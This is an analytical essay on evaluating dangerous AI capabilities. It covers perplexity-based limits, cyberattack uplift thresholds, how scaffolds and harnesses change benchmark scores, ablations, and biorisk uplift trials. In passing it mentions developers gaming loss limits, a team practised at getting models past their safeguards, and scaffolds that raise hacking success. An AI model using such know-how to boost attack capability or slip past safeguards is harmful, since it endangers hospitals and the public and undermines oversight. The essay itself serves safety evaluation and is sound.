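The first three models differ by 22 points in capability but hardly at all in loss. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Anyone who relied on perplexity alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period.

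The Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026) summarises Kaplan's other two objections, which concern how companies would respond to a limit. A developer could adjust training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. Developers would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train.

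*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates how much AI progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Ivanov used 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a linear formula that predicted each model's capability score from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models were improving by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the usual pace would remain under the limit (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov concludes that such a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, if the pattern also holds for the leading companies' models. A real limit might slow progress even less, because companies would move money and staff into whatever it did not restrict.

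Ivanov also gives an extreme example of how a developer could cheat. A model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z because it gives the correct token a probability of zero.

Loss per token is hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.59. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would remove the difference, and several OpenAI employees responded that this adjustment was easy. But the companies would still be measuring loss on different text unless they agreed on a common sample.

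Kaplan's evidence rules out a limit based on perplexity alone, but Pachocki had also asked for "other measurements". Kaplan would keep sharing loss data and add a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. They disagree mainly about how much weight to give perplexity. Kaplan describes loss as giving "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound", which suggests treating unusually low perplexity as a reason to test a model more thoroughly, but not treating high perplexity as a reason to test it less. A threshold based only on perplexity measured after pretraining would completely discount later training, tools and scaffolds.

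### Rewriting a poor threshold

A strict-sounding threshold might read, "The model independently provides significant, novel cyberattack capabilities that are not available from public sources." A model that let thousands of amateurs break into hospitals with published exploits would not reach it. "Independently" rules out tools and human help, "novel" rules out published methods, and the final phrase does not account for the work of finding and combining public information. The threshold also doesn't quantify "significant" or specify an attacker or a target.

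A better version might read:

A model reaches this threshold if people with basic computing training can take control of at least 20 percentage points more of the test servers with the model than without any language model. Both groups have five working days, a budget of $1,000, web access and public tools. The group with the model may also add any publicly available scaffold or tool. Evaluators use servers of the kind small hospitals use, which the model has not seen. They count every success, however the system produced it, unless it depended on something available only in the test. The developer treats the threshold as reached unless a 95% confidence interval for the gain lies entirely below 20 points, and repeats the test when a better scaffold or tool appears.

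The new version measures how much the model raises attackers' success rate, because attackers who can already break in don't need the model. It names the attacker, the target and the budget, so a reviewer who thinks the attack would cost too much or require too much expertise can check this against a stated limit. The 20-point threshold should come from an estimate of harm. If such attackers try to break into 1,000 hospital servers a year, a 20-point increase means up to 200 more successful attacks. A developer who thinks 50 more would be intolerable should choose five points instead.

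Retrieval and tool use count in full because the attackers have both. Excluding anything available only in the test removes successes that relied on copied flags or exposed answers, and fresh servers show whether a memorised method works on new targets. The comparison group has no language model because each new model could otherwise look harmless beside the last one. California and OpenAI restrict their baselines for the same reason.

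Applying the threshold to the confidence interval makes the developer responsible for resolving doubt. In the example at the start of this section, novices succeeded on nine of 20 servers with the model and six of 20 without it. The gain is 15 points, below the threshold, but with so few servers the 95% interval runs from about −15 to 45 points, so the developer would have to strengthen its safeguards or run a larger test. This rule will sometimes delay a harmless model, but the developer can shorten the delay by testing more people on more servers. A rule that required proof of danger would give developers a reason to test as few as possible.

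## Testing the model with tools and scaffolding

Even if a threshold covers any public scaffold or tool that attackers could add, evaluators still have to choose which system to test. They can run the bare model, the model in a standard scaffold, the product as customers buy it, or the best system that a capable attacker could build. The same model may score below the threshold in one test and far above it in another.

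In a bare-model test, the model answers a question without tools, stored notes or a second attempt. The test is easy to run and repeat, and it is useful for measuring the effect of a change in training. But few attackers would work this way, and researchers have known for years how much the test leaves out. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed published results on five kinds of improvement made after training: tools, prompting, scaffolds, choosing among several answers, and generating data for fine-tuning. They estimated how much extra training computation would have raised the score by the same amount. Most of the improvements were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some to more than a twentyfold one, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the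 original training. These figures describe the models of 2023, and developers have since built several of the techniques into their products.

A standard scaffold gives every model the same tools and memory, which makes comparisons fairer. The ARC Prize Foundation takes this approach with ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which players must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score compares the number of actions a player needs with a human baseline. The Decoder reported that when OpenAI questioned the official set-up, ARC Prize replied that leaving out each company's special settings keeps the comparison fair. But the same scaffold can suit one model and handicap another.

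The product as sold includes whatever memory and tools the company provides, so it is the best guide to what an ordinary customer can do. It also includes safeguards, and if the model refuses a task, the evaluator doesn't learn whether the model could have done it. OpenAI therefore tested GPT-6 Astra without its production safeguards on ExploitBench, where models turn known software flaws into working exploits. Astra scored 100%, compared with 78.5% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That result applies to someone who has bypassed the safeguards or stolen the model. A separate test of the product can show how hard the safeguards are to bypass.

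For a danger threshold, the right system to test is the best one an attacker could build, because attackers don't have to use the evaluators' scaffold. It is also the most expensive to test, and evaluators can never be sure they have found it. They can at least limit the search to systems the attacker could afford. Even a small budget can be enough for a high benchmark score. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on a compressed open-weight model that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. It ran for nine hours on a single professional graphics card, with no internet access.

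### How much the scaffold changes the score

Some of the largest measured effects of scaffolding come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games. OpenAI's engineers were puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at the games, because it had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the poor performance to the official scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest moves once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping old moves, used compaction, which summarises a conversation when it grows too long. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

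A more elaborate scaffold, or "harness", raised the same model's score on the same games from 13% to 95.35%. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game, and use the program to plan its moves. Part of the gain came because the team reran any game that scored below 80, allowing more reasoning, and kept the better result. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, were the same for both scores.

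ARC Prize now publishes two results for some models. Its standard scaffold lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations, as OpenAI had recommended. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize figures for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, which scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard scaffold. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at each level of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

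| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The adapter was also cheaper at every level. Within the standard scaffold, the run with maximum effort cost about $26,000 and scored far higher than the run with no reasoning, which cost about $50,000. An evaluator who restricts reasoning to save money may therefore spend more and underestimate what the model can do.

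Comparing scores across the two columns is misleading. In the standard scaffold, Astra scored 55 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the semi-private games. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in that scaffold with Astra's 99.9% with the adapter makes the gain between models look like 92 points.

Scaffolds have smaller but still large effects on a general test of AI assistants. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose tasks involve web research, files and several steps of reasoning. The simplest scaffold, ReAct, has the model alternate between reasoning and acting. Another divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that checks progress. The third has the model write a complete plan and then carry it out. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% correctly with ReAct and 84% with the planner,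 actor and rater.

That 28-point gap excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. Some of the gap may also be due to tools. ReAct had a web browser where the others had a search tool, and it lacked their text editor, while the two planning scaffolds had identical tools and did about equally well with Opus. Starace switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money, and the effect might differ with it on. For GPT-5.5, the gap on the same questions was only about six points.

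Before the experiment, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. This held for the three Claude models on the easier questions, where the gap between scaffolds shrank from 25 points for the weakest model to three for Opus, the strongest. It did not hold on the harder questions, where the gap was 26 points for the weakest model, 22 for the middle one and 28 for Opus. The planning scaffolds performed better than ReAct with fewer tool calls. On the harder questions they averaged about nine and six per attempt, compared with 22 for ReAct.

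Starace also cites earlier work by Pimpale and colleagues, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on the software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with more. Because better elicitation can raise scores, the evaluation group METR treats its measurements as lower bounds. It spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning scaffolds for two models and much less on the others.

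On average, scaffolds have less effect on some measures of behaviour. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) scored 60,112 responses from six models on benchmarks for bias, truthfulness, flattery and needless refusals. ReAct and a multi-agent scaffold each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. A "map-reduce" scaffold, which splits a task among several workers and merges their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points.

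Gringras traced the larger drop to how the scaffold divided up multiple-choice questions. It usually left out the choices, so workers answered an open question and a final step converted their answers into a choice. Changing a question's format, and with it the scoring method, shifts measured safety by roughly 5 to 20 points even without a scaffold, so the drop is poor evidence that the models had become less safe. The effects also varied widely between models. On the flattery benchmark, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a scaffold is harmless for one model just because its average effect across six models was small.

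### Removing one component at a time

Reviewers who see a large scaffold effect often want to know how much each part contributed. Engineers measure this with an ablation, an experiment in which they remove one component, repeat the test and compare the scores. For example, they could run an ablation on a system that attacks 100 practice servers using a model, a set of hacking tools and a file of notes that the model keeps.

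1. The evaluators fix the servers, the time limit and the budget, then run the complete system several times to see how much its score varies by chance.
2. They remove the tools, leave everything else alone, and run the system on the same servers.
3. They put the tools back, remove the notes, and run it again.
4. They subtract each reduced score from the full score. The difference is what that component added *when the others were present*.
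5. They remove both components together, to find out whether the separate differences explain the whole gain.

The budget needs particular care, because a scaffold often helps partly by giving the model more attempts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) studies scaffolds that improve themselves during a run and compares them with a version that keeps refining its answers while the scaffold stays fixed. If the changing scaffold does better with the same computation, extra attempts cannot explain the difference. On ARC-AGI-3, the paper reports a clear benefit from letting the scaffold change.

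Chance can also change the score between runs. If a system takes over 60 of 100 servers with a component and 55 without it, and the two runs are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −9 to 19 points. Testing both versions on the same servers usually narrows the interval, but a drop of five servers in a single run is weak evidence that the component had any effect.

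Even with perfect measurements, the effects of the components need not add up. Suppose the evaluators get these results:

| System | Servers taken, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 10 |
| Model with tools | 15 |
| Model with notes | 12 |
| Model with tools and notes | 60 |

Removing the tools from the complete system costs 48 servers, and removing the notes costs 45. Those losses total 93, although the system only took 60 servers in the first place. Adding each component separately to the bare model gains five and two, or seven in total. The true gain from adding both is 50. Tools are of little use to a model that forgets what they found, and a model without tools discovers little worth writing down. The part of the gain that appears only when both are present is

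$$60 - 15 - 12 + 10 = 43$$

The opposite happens when components duplicate each other. Suppose the model compromises 10 servers with no scanner, 50 with either of two scanners, and 52 with both. Removing one scanner lowers the total by only two, so a hasty reviewer would conclude that scanners hardly matter, even though removing both would lower it by 42.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, can still divide the credit so that the shares add up. It averages a component's contribution over every possible order of adding the components. In the table above, the tools add five if they come first and 48 if they come second, which averages to 26.5. The notes get 23.5, and the two shares total 50. This is a reasonable way to share credit, but it doesn't predict what happens if an attacker lacks the tools. In that case the score falls by 48, and an evaluator should report that figure.

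GPT-6 Astra's results show an interaction of this kind. In the standard scaffold, going from low to maximum reasoning effort raised the score by 45 points. With the adapter, the same change added less than one point, partly because the score was already close to 100%. Someone who ran the ablation only with the adapter would have concluded that reasoning effort was unimportant.

Large systems make the problem worse. A system with five removable components has 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations, but a standard ablation tests six of them: the complete system and five versions with one component missing. Frieder attributes the ARC system's performance to many complementary choices in design, training and inference rather than any single one. Removing one component at a time from such a system is a poor way to learn what another team would need to copy.

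### Why a large scaffold effect doesn't mean a weak model

When GPT-6 Astra appeared, The Next Web ran the headline *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can learn any skill a person can.) The article was right that the choice of scaffold moved the score from 62.7% to 99.9%. The security company AISLE has made a similar claim about hacking, that the system matters more than the model. But a scaffold's effect is what it adds to one particular model, and this can't establish how good the model is, as a second invented example shows.

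| | No scaffold | With scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 5 | 10 |
| Newer model | 10 | 60 |

The newer model scores 60 with the scaffold and 10 without it, and the older model scores 10 with the scaffold. A reviewer could therefore credit 50 of the newer model's 60 points either to the scaffold or to the improvement over the older model, and both subtractions would be correct. The scaffold has a large effect because the newer model can use it, whereas the older model gains only five points.

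A scaffold can make a weaker model perform worse. In *Continual-ARC* (2026), a Qwen model solved 31 of 100 unfamiliar puzzles in a plain loop but only 18 in a scaffold that let it store programs and notes. It had trouble operating the scaffold. After training that included practice with the scaffold, it solved between 47 and 52.

The same check is possible for Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, with retained reasoning and compaction, scored 38.3% on the public games, while Astra, with the same two features, scored close to 100% on the semi-private ones. The comparison is rough because the two sets of games differ, but the gap is far too large for the scaffold alone to explain. The adapter preserves the model's own earlier thoughts and contains no hints about the games, so it is odd to credit the result to the harness instead of the model.

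### Whether a scaffold reveals a capability or creates one

A deeper objection is that elicitation may give a model a skill it didn't have before. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar et al., 2024) points out that language models learn quickly from the text they are given. A well-designed prompt or scaffold might therefore teach a model the task during the test. Evaluators would then report an existing capability when the model had only just acquired it with their help. The paper warns that this leads people to overestimate models, and it treats the problem of distinguishing between revealing a capability and creating one as unsolved.

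This is a serious objection for a scientist who wants to know where a skill lies. A high score in a good scaffold can't resolve it, but other evidence can help. The scientist can check what the scaffold contains. A model can't learn how to attack a server from a memory file that starts empty, but it might from a prompt with five worked attacks. The scientist can also test the model on tasks that the worked examples don't resemble. If the model needed the examples only to learn the answer format, it should do well on those tasks too. Another test is to put several models into the same scaffold, because a skill contained mostly in the scaffold should appear with almost any competent model.

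These tests won't always show whether the model already had a capability. *Continual-ARC* found that training had taught Qwen how to operate the scaffold and something about the puzzles themselves, so the improvement came partly from access to old skills and partly from new learning. In the terms of *The Master Key Hypothesis*, one capability was latent before training and another was absent. A researcher may have to describe such a result as a mixture, and "the model can do this when shown two examples" is often a more useful finding than a judgment about what it could already do.

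For safety, the main question is what the model and scaffold can do together. If an amateur can download both and use them to shut down a hospital, the patients are in the same danger whether the scaffold revealed the model's skill or created it. An evaluator who subtracts the scaffold's contribution is estimating only the harm an attacker could do without it.

A developer deciding how to respond still needs to know how much of the skill comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. Suppose amateurs using a new model in a public scaffold can take over 60 of 100 hospital servers. If they could take over 55 with an older, freely downloadable model in the same scaffold, withholding the new model would save only five. The danger would be just as great, but hospitals would gain more from fixing their servers. If they could take over only 10 with the older model, withholding the new one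 would save 50. Evaluators should therefore test the strongest freely available model in the same scaffold before they recommend a safeguard.

Knowing whether a skill comes mainly from the model or the scaffold also helps with forecasting. If it comes mainly from the scaffold, a better scaffold could make models that people have already downloaded more dangerous, and developers can't recall those models. If it comes mainly from the model, a sharp increase in the skill is more likely to come with the next model release.

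Anwar and colleagues' warning about overestimation does apply to safety in one case. If evaluators spent months building a scaffold that no attacker could reproduce, the combination of model and scaffold they tested is not a threat.

### Scaffolds that contain the answer

People who build a scaffold after studying the test tasks can write part of the solution into it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper in which the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the benchmark, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on one game when it used a scaffold that people had built by hand. On another game, it still scored 0.0% with the scaffold. A reviewer who saw only the first game would think the scaffold had brought out a powerful general ability, when it had supplied knowledge that happened to fit that game.

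*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) measured how much such knowledge helps. The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol in two general-purpose scaffolds and two designed for ARC-AGI-3, at two levels of reasoning effort.

| Scaffold | Extra-high effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| General | 70.8 | 89.6 |
| General, with an improved prompt | 77.3 | 91.0 |
| Same, with scripted handling of game resets | 84.6 | 93.3 |
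| Fully specialised for the benchmark | 92.2 | 97.9 |

At the lower effort, the improved prompt added 6.5 points, and an attacker could use the same prompt for other tasks. Specialising the scaffold for the benchmark added another 14.9 points, but that gain might not carry over to other tasks. At maximum effort, the specialised scaffold was only 6.9 points ahead of the better general one. With more reasoning, the model apparently derived some of what people had written into the scaffold. Removing task-specific knowledge may therefore lower the estimate of danger by less than the lower-effort results suggest, and evaluators should repeat the test with a larger reasoning budget before settling on a discount.

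In a cyberattack evaluation, task-specific knowledge might be a line in the prompt telling the model to check the login page first, because the evaluators know the flaw is there. It might also be a script that restarts the target whenever an attack crashes it, which real attackers don't have. Evaluators can look for such help by listing everything in the scaffold that was written or changed after someone saw the test servers. They can then delete those parts, or test the model with the same scaffold on servers the scaffold's builders have never seen. Only the performance that remains is evidence about attackers who lack the same information.

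Some attackers do know details of the target's network in advance. A criminal who attacks any company with weak security knows little about each target, but an intelligence agency may spend months mapping one ministry's network and write a scaffold for that network alone. A former employee could supply the same details from memory. For these attackers, a hint about the login page may be realistic, and removing it would make it too easy for the model to pass as safe.

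Models can also write scaffolds themselves, which weakens the argument that only experts could have built one. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026), frontier models built a complete scaffold for ARC-AGI-3, used it on five practice games, and revised all the code twice. Scores across 27 attempts ranged from zero to nearly the maximum. Revisions often failed to help on other games or damaged something that had worked. The average attempt is therefore a poor guide to the danger, because an attacker who can test scaffolds can generate many and keep the best.

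Evaluators can handle this uncertainty by reporting three scores for the same servers: one with a public general-purpose scaffold, one with the best scaffold a model wrote for itself within the attacker's budget, and one with a scaffold that experts tailored to the target. If these are 20%, 35% and 60%, a hospital worried about amateurs should look at the first two, and a ministry worried about a foreign intelligence service should look at the third.

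## Choosing a baseline when the information is public

A success rate of 60% shows what attackers could do with a model and its scaffold. To learn how much danger the model adds, evaluators also need to know what the same attackers could do without the model. Reviewers often skip this comparison and point out that everything in the model's answer was already online. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) quotes an official example of this discounting. In January 2024, the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology concluded that language models did not significantly increase the risk of a bioweapon, because they "do not provide new information" beyond what the internet offers.

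That conclusion may have been right about the models of the time, but the commission's reason doesn't establish it. As the Nth Country Experiment showed, turning public information into something useful can take a lot of work. People have to find it, select the reliable parts, combine them, correct the errors and apply the result. Suppose a novice with a search engine has a 60% chance of managing each of these five steps, and the steps are independent. The chance of managing all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If a model raises the chance at each step to 80%, the chance of managing all five rises to about 33%, even though the model has provided no secret information.

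Uplift is the difference between two success rates:

$$U = P(\text{success} \mid \text{model and existing resources}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{existing resources alone})$$

Uplift is the success rate with AI minus the success rate with existing resources alone, such as search engines, textbooks and public tools. Both rates must describe similar people with the same time and money. Because both groups can use the public information, the subtraction already removes what it contributes by itself. In the earlier example, the uplift for novices attacking 20 practice servers is 45% − 30% = 15 percentage points. A reviewer who lowers this figure further because the methods were public subtracts that information's contribution twice.

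Uplift can also be negative if a model misleads people or wastes their time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) prefer to divide the success rate with the model by the rate without it. This ratio is easy to compare across tasks, but it can hide how much harm is at stake. An increase from 0.1% to 0.5% is fivefold but adds only four successes per 1,000 attempts, while an increase from 50% to 75% is 1.5-fold and adds 250. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has given people a new capability. This sign is unreliable in small trials, because even if none of 20 people succeeds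 without the model, the true success rate without it could still be as high as 14%.

### Marginal risk

The public-information argument is much stronger when it comes with a comparison. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a method for making one in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The method assesses the marginal risk of open models, whose weights anyone can download. Marginal risk is the risk of misuse that these models add beyond what existing technology or closed models already allow.

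Their framework has six steps. An analyst names the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have, then describes the existing risk and the existing defences. The analyst looks for evidence that open models add to the risk only after these three steps. The last two steps are to assess how easily people could defend against any added risk and to state the uncertainties and assumptions.

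The framework is well reasoned. Withholding a model deprives researchers and businesses of it, and doesn't prevent harm that people would cause just as easily without it. An analyst who looks only at alarming outputs will also overlook defences that still work, such as email filters, which can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it.

Under this framework, a model can add risk even when the harm was already possible. People had long used Photoshop to make fake sexual images of others without their consent, but Kapoor and colleagues found that open models still posed a considerable marginal risk, because someone could adapt a model to depict a specific person and non-experts could then use it easily. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low. They stated that this judgment assumed defenders would keep better access to the best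 tools, so a later reader knows what to recheck.

It is hard to know what to assume while evidence is missing. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six, though they added that this did not make the studies wrong. A reader could mistake "nobody has demonstrated a marginal risk" for "there is no marginal risk", and few evaluators have gathered the evidence that would settle the question. Almost three years later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reported that most evaluations still did not compare models systematically with existing tools.

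### The trials of 2024

Biology has some of the best comparisons because researchers have run trials in which only some participants used a model. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes one by RAND, an American research organisation, using two models from the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three played attackers, and each wrote a plan for one of four scenarios. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had a language model. Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per member. Experts then scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility.

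The teams with a model averaged 3.30 and those without averaged 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models of the time. The models' worrying outputs also generally mirrored information "readily available on the internet", which they took as a further sign that the models did not substantially increase the risk.

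The trial had too few teams to rule out a moderate effect. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to 0.8 points for the effect. One of the two models also refused many detailed questions, so the result partly reflects its safeguards.

An additional team with experience in getting models past their safeguards scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams in the study, though fewer experts judged its plan and those experts skipped a discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores. Mouton and colleagues attributed the team's biological score to diligent reading of the academic literature rather than to the model. The other teams could have read the same papers, but this one made better use of them. This supports the view that the model wasn't the source of danger in this trial, but it also shows that the value of public information depends heavily on who reads it.

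*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a larger trial by OpenAI, in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students individually answered questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. The two gains are not directly comparable, because the biologists had a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions.

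OpenAI described the uplift as "at most" mild and not statistically significant. But this verdict depended on the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance level by the number of comparisons, so with 20 comparisons the threshold is 0.25%. The correction reduces the risk of mistaking luck for an effect, but also makes real effects harder to detect. In a footnote, OpenAI said the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. It also warned that missing a real danger may be much worse than raising a false alarm.

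Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that the findings of both trials "should not be considered conclusive" because their designs had serious limitations. The trials also provided little evidence about later models. Fortune (2025) reported that by June 2025 OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the High threshold for biology.

### Novices in the laboratory and at the computer

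The 2024 trials tested only what people could write down. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little or no laboratory experience work in a laboratory for eight weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. Participants could try each of five tasks as many times as they liked, but staff gave them no instruction. Three core tasks together modelled the production of a virus, and the main measure was how many people completed all three.

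| Outcome | With models | Internet only | p-value (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with models and five without, so the trial gives no sign of uplift on its main measure. But participants with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The researchers also pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They planned this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

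The participants' experience helps explain the modest results. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often recommended the wrong materials for a task that required analysing genetic sequences. Novices could not always recognise such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model.

Models helped novices much more with tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. The ratio of the accuracies is about 3.4, and the uplift is about 12 percentage points.

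On a virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. Experts with internet access but no models scored 22.2%, though they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and might have done better with more time. The trial was also less rigorous than the laboratory one, because ten of the novices answered most of the written questions. These novices alternated between working with and without models instead of being randomly assigned to one condition.

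The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices who used models averaged 25.3%. The novices were evidently not getting the best out of the models, so people with more practice might gain more. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every uplift trial include the model alone as a third condition, because otherwise evaluators cannot tell whether a poor result comes from the model or its users.

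Zhang and colleagues also found that the share of responses with major error corrections was 37 percentage points higher among those written with models (95% confidence interval: 6 to 67), whereas the amount of independent research did not change significantly. The interval is very wide, and AI annotators identified the corrections, but the result is evidence against the idea that a model merely saves people a web search.

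In one set of tasks, novices did no better with the models, scoring 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. The researchers had given everyone the published paper on which the tasks were based, and they suspect that this removed most of what the models could offer, since nobody had to search for it. Model refusals and a missing part of the instructions also affected the scores, so this explanation remains a guess. But when evaluators give the control group the right document, their baseline leaves out the work real novices would have to do to find it.

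### A strict test of planning

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, most of whom worked for Amazon, tested an unreleased model on a larger scale in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). They asked 527 non-experts to write plans for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used the model from the start, some never used it, and others wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

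The team called the uplift "material" only if, on at least one measure, the model improved both new and revised plans by at least 10% of the scale each, and both gains remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. Only the radiological plans met these criteria. Amazon then added safeguards, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when the team retested it.

These results offer some support for sceptics. Experts judged the model's instruction to be at expert level or better in 69% of the chemical cases they rated and 19% of the biological ones, yet the team found no material uplift in either field. An answer can impress an expert without helping its reader much more than a search engine would. An evaluator who judged only the quality of the answers would have overestimated the danger.

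But the rule could also miss real uplift. Suppose a model greatly improves plans people write from scratch but slightly worsens plans they have already written. The model would fail the test, even though an attacker could use it from the start. This case is realistic, because Gupta and colleagues found that the two effects went in opposite directions in at least one field.

### What a null result can hide

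A null result means that researchers did not detect an effect, which is different from showing that the effect is absent or small. The difference matters most when success is rare. Suppose 5% of novices succeed without a model and 10% with one, so that the model doubles the number of successful attackers. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is

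$$n \approx \frac{\left[\,1.96\sqrt{2 \times 0.075 \times 0.925} + 0.84\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.90}\,\right]^2}{(0.10-0.05)^2} \approx 435$$

where 0.075 is the average of the two rates. With 75 people in each group, the chance of detecting the increase is only about 21%. Four such trials out of five would fail to find it, and a reviewer could cite each of them as evidence that the model adds nothing.

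Hong and colleagues had about 76 people per group because they expected completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Far fewer people finished, and the researchers calculated that this left the trial with only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The same trial is good evidence against a very large effect. Its completion rates imply an uplift of between about −9 and 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval). A developer with a threshold of 20 points could reasonably say that these models fell below it for novices working under these conditions. A developer with a threshold of three points could not say this, and even three points could be too much for an attack that might kill thousands of people.

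Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want researchers to run an equivalence test instead of reporting "no significant difference". In this test, researchers state in advance the largest uplift they would accept, and claim safety only if the data rule out anything larger. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend that studies have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. They want results reported both with and without corrections for multiple comparisons, so that a strict correction cannot hide a warning sign.

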